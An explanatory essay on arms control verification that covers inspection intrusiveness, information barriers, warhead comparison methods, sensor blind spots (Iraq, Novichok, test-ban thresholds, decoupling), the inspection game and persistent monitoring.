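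During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, before satellites were good enough to check a freeze. SALT I later succeeded without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman credit to better satellites. In the first round of the INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same rights in American factories. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked to monitor just one factory, with a sensor designed to identify banned missiles and reveal little about other missiles.

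The Soviet ceiling also rose in the second round. The political leadership decided that the military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, which inspectors might expose without weakening the country. The leadership's opinion of Soviet secrets had changed much more than the secrets themselves. This is the theory's weak point, because if officials define the ceiling, opponents of arms control can always claim secrecy, and historians reading the files may take that claim at face value.

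Earlier scholars, including Krass, treated domestic politics as the main obstacle to verification. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off is usually severe, so neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. The INF case fits both accounts. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

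The model also simplifies by assuming that monitors never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest false alarm rate would not change the results, though it would make deals harder to sustain because a state that complied might be punished anyway. Only one state can arm in the main model, but they get similar results in an online appendix where two can. They also point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

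### Which technologies are hardest to limit

The gap between the floor and the ceiling is wider for some weapons than for others. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who look at how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely both the armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer, which raises the floor. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who get close will see many things the treaty doesn't cover, which lowers the ceiling.

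| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites were enough | Uranium enrichment: states accepted regular inspections |
| Many uses | Warships: treaties relied on intelligence | Biotechnology and anti-satellite weapons: no agreed verification |

A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley cautions that this was only one reason the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspectorate. Its negotiators also quarrelled over export controls and research into defences.

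A technology can move from one cell to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in silos and launching satellites from separate pads with larger rockets. Reconnaissance satellites had improved, and the missiles had also become easier to recognise.

Better sensors do not necessarily make a deal easier to reach. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, proposes three tests for a new monitoring technology: whether it helps a state watch without the other's cooperation, whether the parties can demonstrate control over the information it collects, and whether it makes cheating easier to hide. A technology that works without cooperation can remove the need for a bargain, as satellites did for missile silos. One that collects information the parties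 cannot show they control may be unacceptable to a host even if it detects more violations.

Daley adds that the host has to consider what future software could extract from stored data. In the scanner example, if someone invented a program that halved the noise in old scans, each scan would leak 2.04 bits instead of the 1.16 it leaked when the host agreed to it, and the host could not take the scans back. The Soviet objection to storing CargoScan images on magnetic tape was a reasonable response to this danger.

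### Counting warheads without measuring them

Past treaties mostly limited missiles and launchers. In the scanner example, the length and the secret thickness were different quantities. Inspectors who had to confirm that an object was a warhead, however, would be measuring the secret itself, because a warhead's radiation and internal shape reveal its design.

In *Image-Based Verification*, a paper from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, McDonald, Seifert and colleagues write that no treaty has used imaging to verify warheads because it is so intrusive, and that its intrusiveness also makes it useful. A US study in the 1990s ranked technologies for counting warheads by confidence, intrusiveness, cost and the burden on inspectors and hosts. It excluded X-ray images as too intrusive. Its top-ranked technology, a gamma-ray imager, had the highest confidence of counting correctly.

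Inspectors can avoid the problem if they only need to know how many warheads there are. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) revived an idea from the early 1990s called the Buddy Tag. The inspecting state issues one tag for each permitted warhead, and the host keeps the tags near the warheads without attaching them. Inspectors announce a visit to one site at short notice. After that, nothing covered by the treaty may enter or leave, and the host has to produce a tag for every warhead there. A motion sensor in each tag shows whether anyone has moved it since the announcement, so the host cannot bring in tags from other sites without being detected.

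Tagging turns a limit on the number of warheads into a ban on untagged ones, which inspectors can check at a single site without counting the whole arsenal. The tags record their own movements and nothing about the weapon. One reviewer suggested switching them on only once an inspection had begun, which would save power and keep them from recording anything earlier.

DeLand and colleagues built and tested a prototype, but they acknowledge that tags cannot reveal a hidden stockpile. The original idea was for missiles, but a warhead fits into many more rooms, so inspectors would have to look in more places and watch the site's perimeter more closely. Tags also don't show that a tagged object is a real warhead, which matters when a host wants credit for destroying one.

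### Hiding the measurement in a box

An information barrier is the most direct way to confirm a warhead without revealing it. In the scanner example, the machine could show the inspectors only a red or green light for length. If the host is honest, the light turns red on 5% of missiles whatever the secret thickness is, so it leaks nothing about the thickness. Detection stays at 91%. The parties could even halve the noise inside the machine and raise detection above 99.9% without revealing more, so in theory the trade-off disappears.

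Laboratories have built two kinds of barriers. One kind checks attributes, which are properties that any warhead of a given type should have. *Arms Control Verification Technologies* (Padilla and Valencia) describes a Sandia test that reads gamma rays to confirm that an object holds more than an agreed amount of plutonium and that its mix of plutonium isotopes is the kind used in weapons. The agreed amount is deliberately low, so that passing the test reveals little about the actual amount. *Next-Generation Arms-Control Agreements Based on Emerging Radiation Detection Technologies* (Hamel) describes a British and Norwegian project that shows its result with red and green lights.

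The other kind compares an object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System has a tamper-resistant case with two separate halves. One half collects and analyses the secret gamma-ray data, and the other handles the operator's commands and reports only yes, no or failure. A template catches more fakes than a list of attributes because a fake has to match the whole measurement, but the system has to store a secret between inspections.

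Some algorithms keep no detailed record. A gamma-ray detector produces one electrical pulse for each ray, and the size of the pulse depends on the ray's energy. Normally the computer builds up a spectrum, a chart of how many pulses occurred at each energy, which can reveal what a weapon contains. Padilla and Valencia describe a program that instead gives each energy band a weight in advance, +1 or −1 if the band helps to identify weapons-grade plutonium and 0 if it doesn't. When a pulse arrives, the program adds that band's weight to a running total and discards the pulse. Only the final total is compared with the expected number. They estimate that the program would distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium even behind 5 centimetres of aluminium.

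Discarding data usually reduces accuracy, and *Development of an Ideal Observer that Incorporates Nuisance Parameters* (2016) gives a way to measure the loss. An ideal observer, the statistical method that makes the best possible use of every pulse, sets an upper bound on performance, but it must store a large amount of sensitive calibration data from a real warhead. The trade-off here is between accuracy and the data stored in the machine, rather than the data shown to inspectors. Engineers can compare programs that store less against the upper bound.

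Reducing an image to a few numbers may not remove the secret information either. McDonald and colleagues warn that an attribute as simple as how many X-rays pass through an object's edge could help someone with other information infer its shape, size and material. They propose a perceptual hash, a short code that a computer calculates from an image and that nobody should be able to turn back into the image. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, but a perceptual hash stays the same when the viewing angle shifts slightly, so two scans of one warhead would still match.

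### Whether the inspector can trust the box

A host that wanted to cheat could build the information barrier to show a green light for any object, and the inspector can't look at the data to check. The host, in turn, worries that the inspector has planted something in the electronics to leak the secret. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), certifying that a barrier has no hidden functions is "exceedingly difficult" and may never be possible to anyone's satisfaction. *Minimally Intrusive Approaches to Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Glaser and Jie, cites research on hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes made to a chip at any stage from specification to manufacture. Researchers have demonstrated some that are smaller than a transistor and that most current detection methods miss.

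This doubt lowers the detection probability. If the inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that the host has rigged the scanner to always show green, the 91% falls to 82%. An inspector who requires at least 80% would have to be at least 88% sure that the scanner wasn't rigged. Repeating the scan doesn't help, because a rigged scanner gives the same wrong answer each time, just as the bias in estimates of Soviet test yields remained when measurements were repeated.

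Inspectors can reduce the risk of a rigged box by choosing at random among identical boxes, testing them on known objects and taking some apart, as the INF rules for neutron detectors allowed in part. Some doubt remains, because a rigged box might work correctly until the host sent it a signal. Physicists have therefore tried to build instruments that never hold the secret.

### Comparing two warheads without learning about either

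*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) adapts the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true, in this case that two objects are identical, without revealing anything else.

The detectors contain no electronics. Each holds tiny droplets of liquid, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons pass through. A generator sends neutrons through the object onto a row of these detectors, and the bubble counts form a shadow of what is inside. That shadow would be secret, so the host first exposes each detector to the complement of the shadow. If the object matches the reference warhead, the old and new bubbles add up to the same total at every position, equal to what the beam would produce with nothing in the way.

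The experiment used 2-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead, under an aluminium hood, and aimed for about 1,200 bubbles per detector. One steel cube lets through about 31% of the neutrons, so it would add roughly 380 bubbles, and the host would load the detector behind it with 820. If a cheat substituted an aluminium cube, which lets through about 53%, the total would rise to about 1,460. A count of 1,200 varies randomly by only about 35, so the swap would be obvious.

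Philippe and colleagues used seven detectors to test one object identical to the reference and four with altered patterns. They repeated each test ten times, with exposures of about four minutes. A matching object passed without revealing its shape or materials, and the method could detect objects that differed significantly. But they tested only one angle and one neutron energy, and a cheater would design a fake to match the reference as closely as possible. They propose letting the inspector choose the angle and energy on the spot.

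The inspector cannot look at the preloaded detectors, so the host could load them to match a fake. To guard against this, the host hands over one set of detectors for each object, including the reference, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object. Suppose there are ten objects, nine fakes and the reference, and the host prepares nine sets to match the fakes and one to match the reference. The cheat is certain to work only if the inspector assigns the matching set to the reference, a chance of 1 in 10. Otherwise at least one object is measured with the wrong detectors. If a mismatch goes undetected 10% of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A second, independent round would cut it to under 4%.

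The host's secret is safe only if the host is honest. A fake warhead leaves a pattern in the bubbles that reveals something about the fake or the real warhead. Philippe and colleagues see this as a deterrent, since cheating would risk the host's secrets.

Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia, objected in R&D World that this method still gives the inspector too little control, because the host prepares the detectors in private. His team built an alternative called CONFIDANTE, in which a single detector sits inside a rotating cylinder. Wherever the cylinder has an opening on one side, it has a solid patch directly opposite. The parties place two objects on opposite sides of the cylinder. If the objects are identical, any drop in neutrons reaching the detector from one is matched by a rise from the other as the cylinder turns, so the detector counts neutrons at a steady rate. The inspector can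 run the machine and watch the count live, because a steady rate reveals no secret information.

In a trial at Livermore, two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide gave a steady count, while two different objects did not. However, if the objects are slightly misaligned, the count starts to show their outlines, so an accident could leak a secret. Marleau suggested reducing the data to a single number as they arrive. That would protect the host, but it would also partly restore the information barrier between the inspector and the measurement.

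Other designs scramble the signal before it reaches the detector. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes a system based on how different isotopes absorb neutrons of particular energies. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports a working version with a single detector. The neutrons pass through the object and then through a filter whose makeup only the host knows, so the detector records the combined effect of both. The inspector measures the reference warhead and the candidate through the same filter and checks whether the results match. Different shapes can give the same result from one angle, so the inspector repeats the comparison from several random angles.

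These systems still record a detailed spectrum. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that it is hard to prove that no secret remains in so much data. It proposes a design without the digital electronics that earlier versions used to record spectra, so neither side would have to vouch for those chips.

All the comparison methods depend on warheads of one type being nearly identical. If manufacturing differences are large enough to measure, a genuine warhead may fail the comparison, which could reveal information about it. The 2017 neutron paper listed this as a question for further study. The methods also need one warhead that the inspector believes is real. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the inspector pick it from a missile on active duty, where a host would be unlikely to keep a dummy. The parties would then have to guard that warhead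 continuously, because every later comparison would depend on it.

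## Blind spots: whether a known limit tells a cheater what is safe

Whatever setting the two sides choose for a sensor, both of them know it. An honest host needs the figure to be sure that the sensor leaves its secrets alone, but a host that plans to cheat can use the same figure as a guide. The Open Skies limit of 3 metres for radar, for example, told every member that the radar could not reliably find a tank. Opponents of capability limits argue that a published ceiling always creates a safe zone of this kind, made up of the sensor's blind spots. The argument has four premises:

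1. The cheater knows the limit.
2. Some violation fits under it.
3. That violation is worth committing.
4. Nothing else would reveal it.

The cheater is safe only if all four are true.

### Iraq before 1991

All four were true in Iraq for most of the 1980s. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the IAEA checked its declared nuclear material. Under the agency's standard agreement of 1972, routine inspectors could go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the state had agreed on in advance. At Tuwaitha, the main research centre near Baghdad, inspectors came about every six months to compare the reactor fuel with Iraq's records, and the fuel was always there.

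The inspectors did not enter most of the other buildings at Tuwaitha. After Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981, Iraqi scientists secretly began learning to enrich uranium. Their main method used huge magnets to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The United States had used it for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it as wasteful, so few Western analysts were looking for it. Iraq built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and never declared it.

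Iraqi officials knew the limit on inspections because they had helped draw up the list of inspection points. The plant at Tarmiya was not on the list, and they thought a bomb was worth the expense. Foreign intelligence services picked up some signs of a weapons programme, and British customs officers seized electrical parts suited to nuclear detonators at Heathrow in March 1990, but nobody outside Iraq knew about the magnets. Allied aircraft bombed Tarmiya in the 1991 war without knowing what it was for. An Iraqi who fled after the war described the programme, and in June 1991 inspectors working under a UN resolution photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi guards fired over their heads.

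Iraq also planned to exploit the inspectors' timetable. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a rushed project to extract uranium from the declared fuel and build a single bomb between inspections. Inspectors who came that November found all the fuel in place because the Iraqis had not yet cut it up. The bombing in January 1991 stopped the project.

The IAEA's measurements of the fuel at Tuwaitha were correct, so a sharper camera would have made no difference. The agency instead widened its inspectors' access. In 1992 its board confirmed that inspectors could demand to visit undeclared sites. When they tried this a year later in North Korea, the country refused and gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. The model agreement of 1997 followed. The agency also began to swab surfaces for dust, which can carry particles of enriched uranium out of a building that inspectors have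 never entered.

### Chemical analysers with a restricted library

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have a blind spot that negotiators created on purpose to protect commercial secrets. Inspectors who visit a chemical plant can analyse samples with an instrument that separates a mixture into its ingredients and breaks each one into fragments, whose weights form a fingerprint. A full analysis would reveal everything in the sample, including ingredients and by-products that would interest a competitor. The software therefore has a restricted mode, in effect an information barrier, which compares the fingerprints with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and shows only the matches.

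An agent that is missing from the library produces no match. For more than twenty years, the convention's annex of chemicals that inspectors look for left out the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Governments had heard of them, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, exposed it in the Russian press in 1992. But in 2013 the scientific advisers to the OPCW, the convention's organisation, still reported that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

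On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, and the OPCW confirmed their finding in April. Dawn Sturgess, who was exposed to the same poison, died that July. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents to the annex, their first change to it, and the addition took effect on 7 June 2020.

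That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list, so the list still had a gap two months after it was extended.

The library's limit was public, the Novichok agents fell outside it, and somebody thought them worth making. Secrecy stopped protecting the agents once somebody used them, because hospitals and government laboratories don't restrict their instruments. It may have protected production and storage for much longer. Yet there is no public evidence that an inspector ever ran a restricted analyser on a sample containing a Novichok, so the library cannot be blamed for a particular miss. The agents were illegal despite the gap, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not.

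A library is easier to correct than a camera. Once its members had agreed on the additions, the OPCW could close the gap by adding new data to the same instruments, without exposing more of an honest chemical company's secrets. But reaching that agreement took 27 years from Mirzayanov's disclosure.

### What the test ban's threshold tells a cheater

In February 2026 the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that runs the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, said the smallest explosion the network can identify is equal to about 500 tons of TNT (CTBTO, 2026). A government that wanted to cheat could take this as the size of a safe test.

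The figure is a cautious worldwide estimate, and the network does better in many places. In 2002, a panel of the US National Academies concluded that the finished network would detect and identify explosions of 100 tons, a tenth of the earlier 1-kiloton goal, anywhere in Europe, Asia, North America or North Africa (Hafemeister, 2007, *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat*). When North Korea tested a bomb of about 600 tons on 9 October 2006, seismometers on four continents promptly detected it.

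The chance of detection also falls gradually as explosions get smaller, so a published limit doesn't mark where cheating becomes safe. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) estimated detection in Asia, Europe and North Africa using the stations that were working in 2007. Where the rock carries seismic waves well, the network would have a 90% chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion and a 10% chance of detecting a 35-ton one. A cheater who stayed just under 90 tons would usually be detected, and one who wanted a 90% chance of escaping detection would have to keep the explosion to about 35 tons.

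That margin covers only one test. The chance of escaping detection twice is 81%, and three times is 73%. Countries have usually needed several tests to trust a new type of weapon, although the council acknowledged that one might be enough to confirm a repair or a first simple design.

A cheater also has to consider future methods of analysis, because the network stores its recordings. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of old data from north-western China. The usual software looks for a sudden rise in signal strength. Kitov's program instead compared the recordings with the wave patterns of 76 earlier events in the region, which can reveal a signal buried in noise. It produced 30 events where the organisation's reviewed bulletin had listed one. Most fell in working hours, which suggests mining and other industry, and no analyst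 has yet checked them. But the method can lower the detection threshold about tenfold, even years after an explosion.

### Muffled explosions

A cheater could also try to make a large test look small by setting it off in a big underground cavity. Much of the explosion's energy then goes into raising the gas pressure in the cavity, so the surrounding rock shakes less. Specialists call this decoupling, and they have good evidence about it from only two nuclear tests.

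| Test | Actual yield | Reduction in apparent yield |
|---|---|---|
| Sterling, United States, 1966 | 380 tons | About 70 times |
| Azgir, Soviet Union, 1976 | 8,000 to 10,000 tons | 12 to 15 times |

Sterling looked like an explosion of about 5 tons. Stations as far away as Canada still recorded Azgir, and press reports at the time identified it as a muffled nuclear test. Both tests took place in salt cavities made by much larger nuclear explosions, which nobody could have hidden.

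It is hard to predict how much muffling will weaken an explosion's seismic signal. Before the Sterling test, calculations had predicted a reduction by a factor of about 125, according to the National Research Council. Nobody has tried a muffled nuclear explosion in hard rock, for which the council assumed a factor of 20 to 40. A cheater who can't test the method without risking detection has to plan for the low end of that range. The council judged that a muffled test could escape detection only below a few kilotons in most of the world, and below a few hundred tons at most in well-monitored places.

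On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of muffling its tests to hide them. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that a second American official put the event at magnitude 2.75. The treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but its data were not enough to determine their cause. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, found a signal from the region around Lop Nur, China's old test site. The signal could fit an explosion, but an earthquake can produce a similar pattern, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

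A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 20 tons under the council's formula for regions that carry seismic waves well. If the explosion was muffled by a factor of 20 to 40, it was actually 400 to 800 tons, which would fit DiNanno's claim that China was preparing tests of hundreds of tons. But this calculation assumes that the event was a muffled explosion, and the same magnitude also fits a small earthquake.

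How useful such a test would be to a cheater depends on its size. Liang, drawing on the council's study, lists safety tests and simple low-yield designs among the uses of explosions below 100 tons, and improved weapon designs among the uses of those between 100 tons and 1 kiloton. If the American accusation is right, China carried out a useful violation below the published limit. Even so, the network recorded something, and the United States accused China publicly.

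On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect muffled nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

### The inspection game

An inspector who cannot check everything can still deter a cheater by being unpredictable. Game theorists call this the inspection game, and Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, worked out an early version for arms control in 1962. In its simplest form, a cheater gains G from a violation that escapes notice and loses L if the inspector catches it. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating pays only when

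(1 − p) × G > p × L

It stops paying once p is larger than G ÷ (G + L).

Suppose a treaty covers ten sites. Each has a fixed sensor that always detects a large violation but never a small one, and the host knows this. The inspector can also visit two randomly chosen sites a month, and a visiting team detects a small violation 90% of the time. The chance of catching a small violation in any month is 2/10 × 90%, or 18%. If the host gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 20 if caught, it expects to lose by cheating once the chance of being caught exceeds 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%.

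| Time the violation takes | Chance of being caught | Host's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | +4.6 |
| 2 months | 33% | +0.2 |
| 3 months | 45% | −3.5 |
| 6 months | 70% | −10.9 |

Without the visits, the small violation would bring the host 10 every time. With them, only a violation that takes two months or less is worth trying. The sensor's blind spot is as large and as public as before, but the host doesn't know which two sites the inspectors will choose next.

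Choosing sites at random matters more than the number of visits. If inspectors went round the sites in a fixed order, each site would get a visit every five months, and the host could fit a three-month violation between two visits at no risk. Every site must also have a chance of being chosen. If inspectors concentrate on the most suspicious sites, a cheater can use the others with less risk. Random visits to the agreed points in Iraq would never have exposed Tarmiya, which wasn't one of them.

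Deterrence also depends on the penalty, because a cheater who faces none has nothing to lose even if the sensors are excellent. If the host's penalty for being caught is 5 instead of 20, the break-even chance rises to 67%, and the same visits deter only violations that take six months or more. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool*, Spring and Dodge (2013) object that the test ban does not specify what would happen to a country that broke it. They quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961, "What counts are the political and military consequences of a violation".

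### Keeping the alarm threshold secret

An inspector can publish what a sensor can record without revealing which reading would trigger a protest. A cheater would then have to leave a wider safety margin, which usually makes the violation less useful.

The United States already has a secret threshold of this kind for nuclear tests. Its own monitoring system is better than the treaty's network, and how much better is classified. This secrecy may deter a cheater, but it does little to persuade anyone else, and the National Research Council noted that it limits how far Washington can use the system in diplomacy. The accusation against China ran into this problem. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, found it unclear why the United States was so confident from seismic signals alone.

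Keeping a detection limit secret suits a state's own satellites and seismometers better than a device on the host's territory. A host can't check that a sensor respects a limit it doesn't know, and an honest host can't tell which lawful activity might bring a complaint. The two sides could publish the device's limit and let the inspector decide only when to protest. That would protect the host's secrets, but an honest host could still face surprise accusations.

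### Adding sensors with different limits

A violation too small for one instrument to detect may be large enough for another. If three sensors each have a 40% chance of catching a violation and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

This approach suits muffled explosions because muffling hides some signals better than others. It works best on the slow vibrations that travel furthest. In one calculation for a 10-kiloton explosion, muffling reduced the signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies but only 15 at ten vibrations a second, which nearby stations can record. A muffled explosion is also more likely to leak radioactive gas. Hafemeister adds that radar satellites can measure ground sinking of 2 to 5 millimetres, which in some cases is enough to find a 1-kiloton test 500 metres down.

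The smallest violations may escape all of these methods at once, so the methods' misses are not independent. For the alleged test of June 2020, nobody had announced any radioactive traces by March 2026, and *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found no sign of a test in the pictures. One would expect both results if there was no test, but also if there was a small, well-contained one.

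More sensitive instruments also produce more false alarms. About 7,000 earthquakes a year exceed magnitude 4 and 60,000 exceed magnitude 3, and analysts have to rule out each one. In a treaty with sensors on the host's territory, each added instrument would be another source of leakage. The National Academies reported in 2023 that global detection had improved since 2012 but that sensitivity to small tests remained a key challenge.

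### A sharper look after an anomaly

Negotiators can use a coarse sensor for routine monitoring and allow a more intrusive one only when something looks wrong. The host then rarely exposes its secrets, and a cheater has to account for both sensors.

Under the test ban treaty, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gases and other evidence after a suspicious event, if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approved. Spring and Dodge warn that a violator could lobby the council to delay or block an inspection while the evidence fades. Half of the xenon-133 decays in about 5 days and half of the argon-37 in 35, though in theory some gas could still seep out after 300 days.

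The location also has to be precise enough. The organisation's location estimates for the two events of June 2020 are about 60 kilometres apart, while a circle of 1,000 square kilometres is about 36 kilometres across. Inspectors would have had to pick one or narrow down the location first.

Nobody can request such a visit yet, because the treaty needs nine more ratifications to enter into force. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, said in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing one in Namibia in November 2026. Even when members have the right to request a visit, they may not use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

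Sensors next to a test site could replace some of these visits. Hafemeister reports that they could detect a nuclear yield equal to 10 kilograms of TNT without revealing weapon secrets. Host states would have to agree to the sensors before facing any accusation.

### Accepting violations too small to matter

The simplest remedy is to accept the blind spot if a state could gain nothing significant by cheating within it. The National Research Council could not identify any significant advantage that a state would gain from nuclear tests below 1 ton, which are essentially impossible to detect from a distance. It thought, however, that such tests might help Russia, which has long experience of them, to maintain or modernise its existing weapons.

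Spring and Dodge reply that a network that misses small tests cannot verify a ban on every yield. Under the older "adequate" standard, the importance of a gap depends on the military value of the missed tests, which changes quickly with size. A gap below 1 ton does the other parties very little harm. A test of several hundred tons could improve a weapon, so they can't dismiss a gap of that size as easily. At old test sites, where analysts can compare signals with recordings of past explosions, the network may detect unmuffled explosions of a few tons or less. A cheater there would have to muffle a test of several hundred tons to hide it, and the rock might not muffle it as much as planned.

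## Coarse but persistent monitoring: what repetition adds and what it leaks

Persistent monitoring is observation that runs continuously or repeats often. An inspector who can't use a sharper sensor can ask to leave a coarse one running. A camera too blurry to identify a missile may still show a truck at a gate that trucks shouldn't use, and it can record that gate all year. Supporters argue that many poor images can replace a good one while exposing less of what the host wants to hide.

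Persistence means watching without gaps that a cheater could use. It differs from frequency (the number of looks in a given time), coverage (the share of the relevant places that a sensor sees) and sharpness (the detail in each look). A seal on a container is persistent because it registers an opening at any hour, but it covers only that container and shows only whether it was opened. A satellite that photographs a whole country once a day has wide coverage but can miss anything that lasts an hour. Open Skies aircraft took fairly sharp pictures over wide areas, but only on occasional flights.

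### Thirty poor looks

If a sensor has a chance p of noticing a violation on each look, and the looks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n looks succeeds is:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a sensor looks once a day and has a 10% chance of detecting a violation each time, it has about a 96% chance of detecting one that lasts 30 days, but only a 27% chance of detecting one that lasts three days. Repetition therefore works best against slow violations, such as building a factory or storing missiles in the open.

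The same formula applies to false alarms. A sensor with a 1% false alarm rate per look has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 looks, so an inspector who protested at the first alarm would wrongly accuse an honest host about three times a year. The inspector can wait for more than one alarm, but that lowers the chance of detecting a real violation.

| Alarms in 30 looks that trigger a protest | Chance of catching the violation | Chance of accusing an honest host |
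|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 26% |
| 2 | 82% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 59% | 0.3% |

An inspector who gets the readings, not only the alarms, can do much better, but the host then has to hand over every reading. If the errors follow a bell curve, averaging the 30 readings catches the same violation more than 99.9% of the time, with a 1% false alarm rate for the whole month.

False alarms also add up when one instrument checks many objects. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which proposes checking satellites for nuclear warheads, sets the false alarm rate at 1 in 1,000 and still estimates up to about 10 false alarms. Inspectors could re-examine 10 satellites, but probably not hundreds.

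These gains depend on the looks failing independently. If there is a 30% chance that the cheater is working under a roof that blocks the sensor, repeated looks can't raise detection above 70%, and 30 looks reach 67%. A fixed limit on the sensor has the same effect, since a radar too coarse to show a tank on one look will not show it on the next.

### How leakage adds up

Averaging also helps an analyst who is after the host's secrets. Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so four readings halve it and 100 readings cut it tenfold. In the invented scanner example, a host that would leak no more than half a bit about a secret thickness had to insist on 2 centimetres of noise. If inspectors scan the same missile n times, the leakage becomes:

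leakage in bits = ½ × log₂[1 + n × (spread of the secret ÷ noise)²]

Four scans leak 1.16 bits, as much as a single scan with half the noise. After 100 scans the total is 3.3 bits, and the analysts know the thickness to within about 0.2 centimetres. Limiting the precision of each reading therefore protects the host only if the treaty also limits the number of readings or the total data that leave the site.

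The parties could instead program the scanner to repeat the same random error in thickness whenever it measures the same missile, so averaging the readings would give the same wrong thickness. The error in length could still vary between scans, so inspectors would keep gaining confidence about the length, which the treaty limits. This doesn't work when the secret and the evidence are the same quantity, as with a warhead's radiation. Any repetition that makes inspectors surer of the warhead also reveals more about its design, unless an information barrier averages the readings without showing them to inspectors.

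Repeated readings can reveal secrets that no single reading shows. A year of observing the trucks at a factory gate shows the delivery days, night shifts, stoppages and output. A power meter running continuously in a data center would also record the facility's routine.

Whether such a pattern counts as leakage can depend on the treaty. The Americans' count of SS-25 missiles leaving Votkinsk exposed more than the INF Treaty required, but it became necessary evidence under the START treaty, which took effect in 1994 and limited mobile long-range missiles. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that mobile missiles are designed to be hard to find, so counting them at the factory gives some confidence that the other side isn't building extra ones.

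### Thirteen years at two factory gates

The United States pressed especially hard for permanent monitoring during the INF negotiations, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. Inspectors took up their posts at Votkinsk and at Magna, Utah, in July 1988. Their right to stay under the treaty ended at midnight on 31 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*.

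The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that satellites could not watch a plant at all times, and that busy traffic made it hard to tell vehicles carrying missiles from the rest. Inspectors visiting on 20 random days a year would have had about a 5% chance of being there when a missile left on a random day, and a 43% chance of being there for at least one of ten such missiles. In practice their chances would have been close to zero, because the plant's managers could have held missiles back until the inspectors went home.

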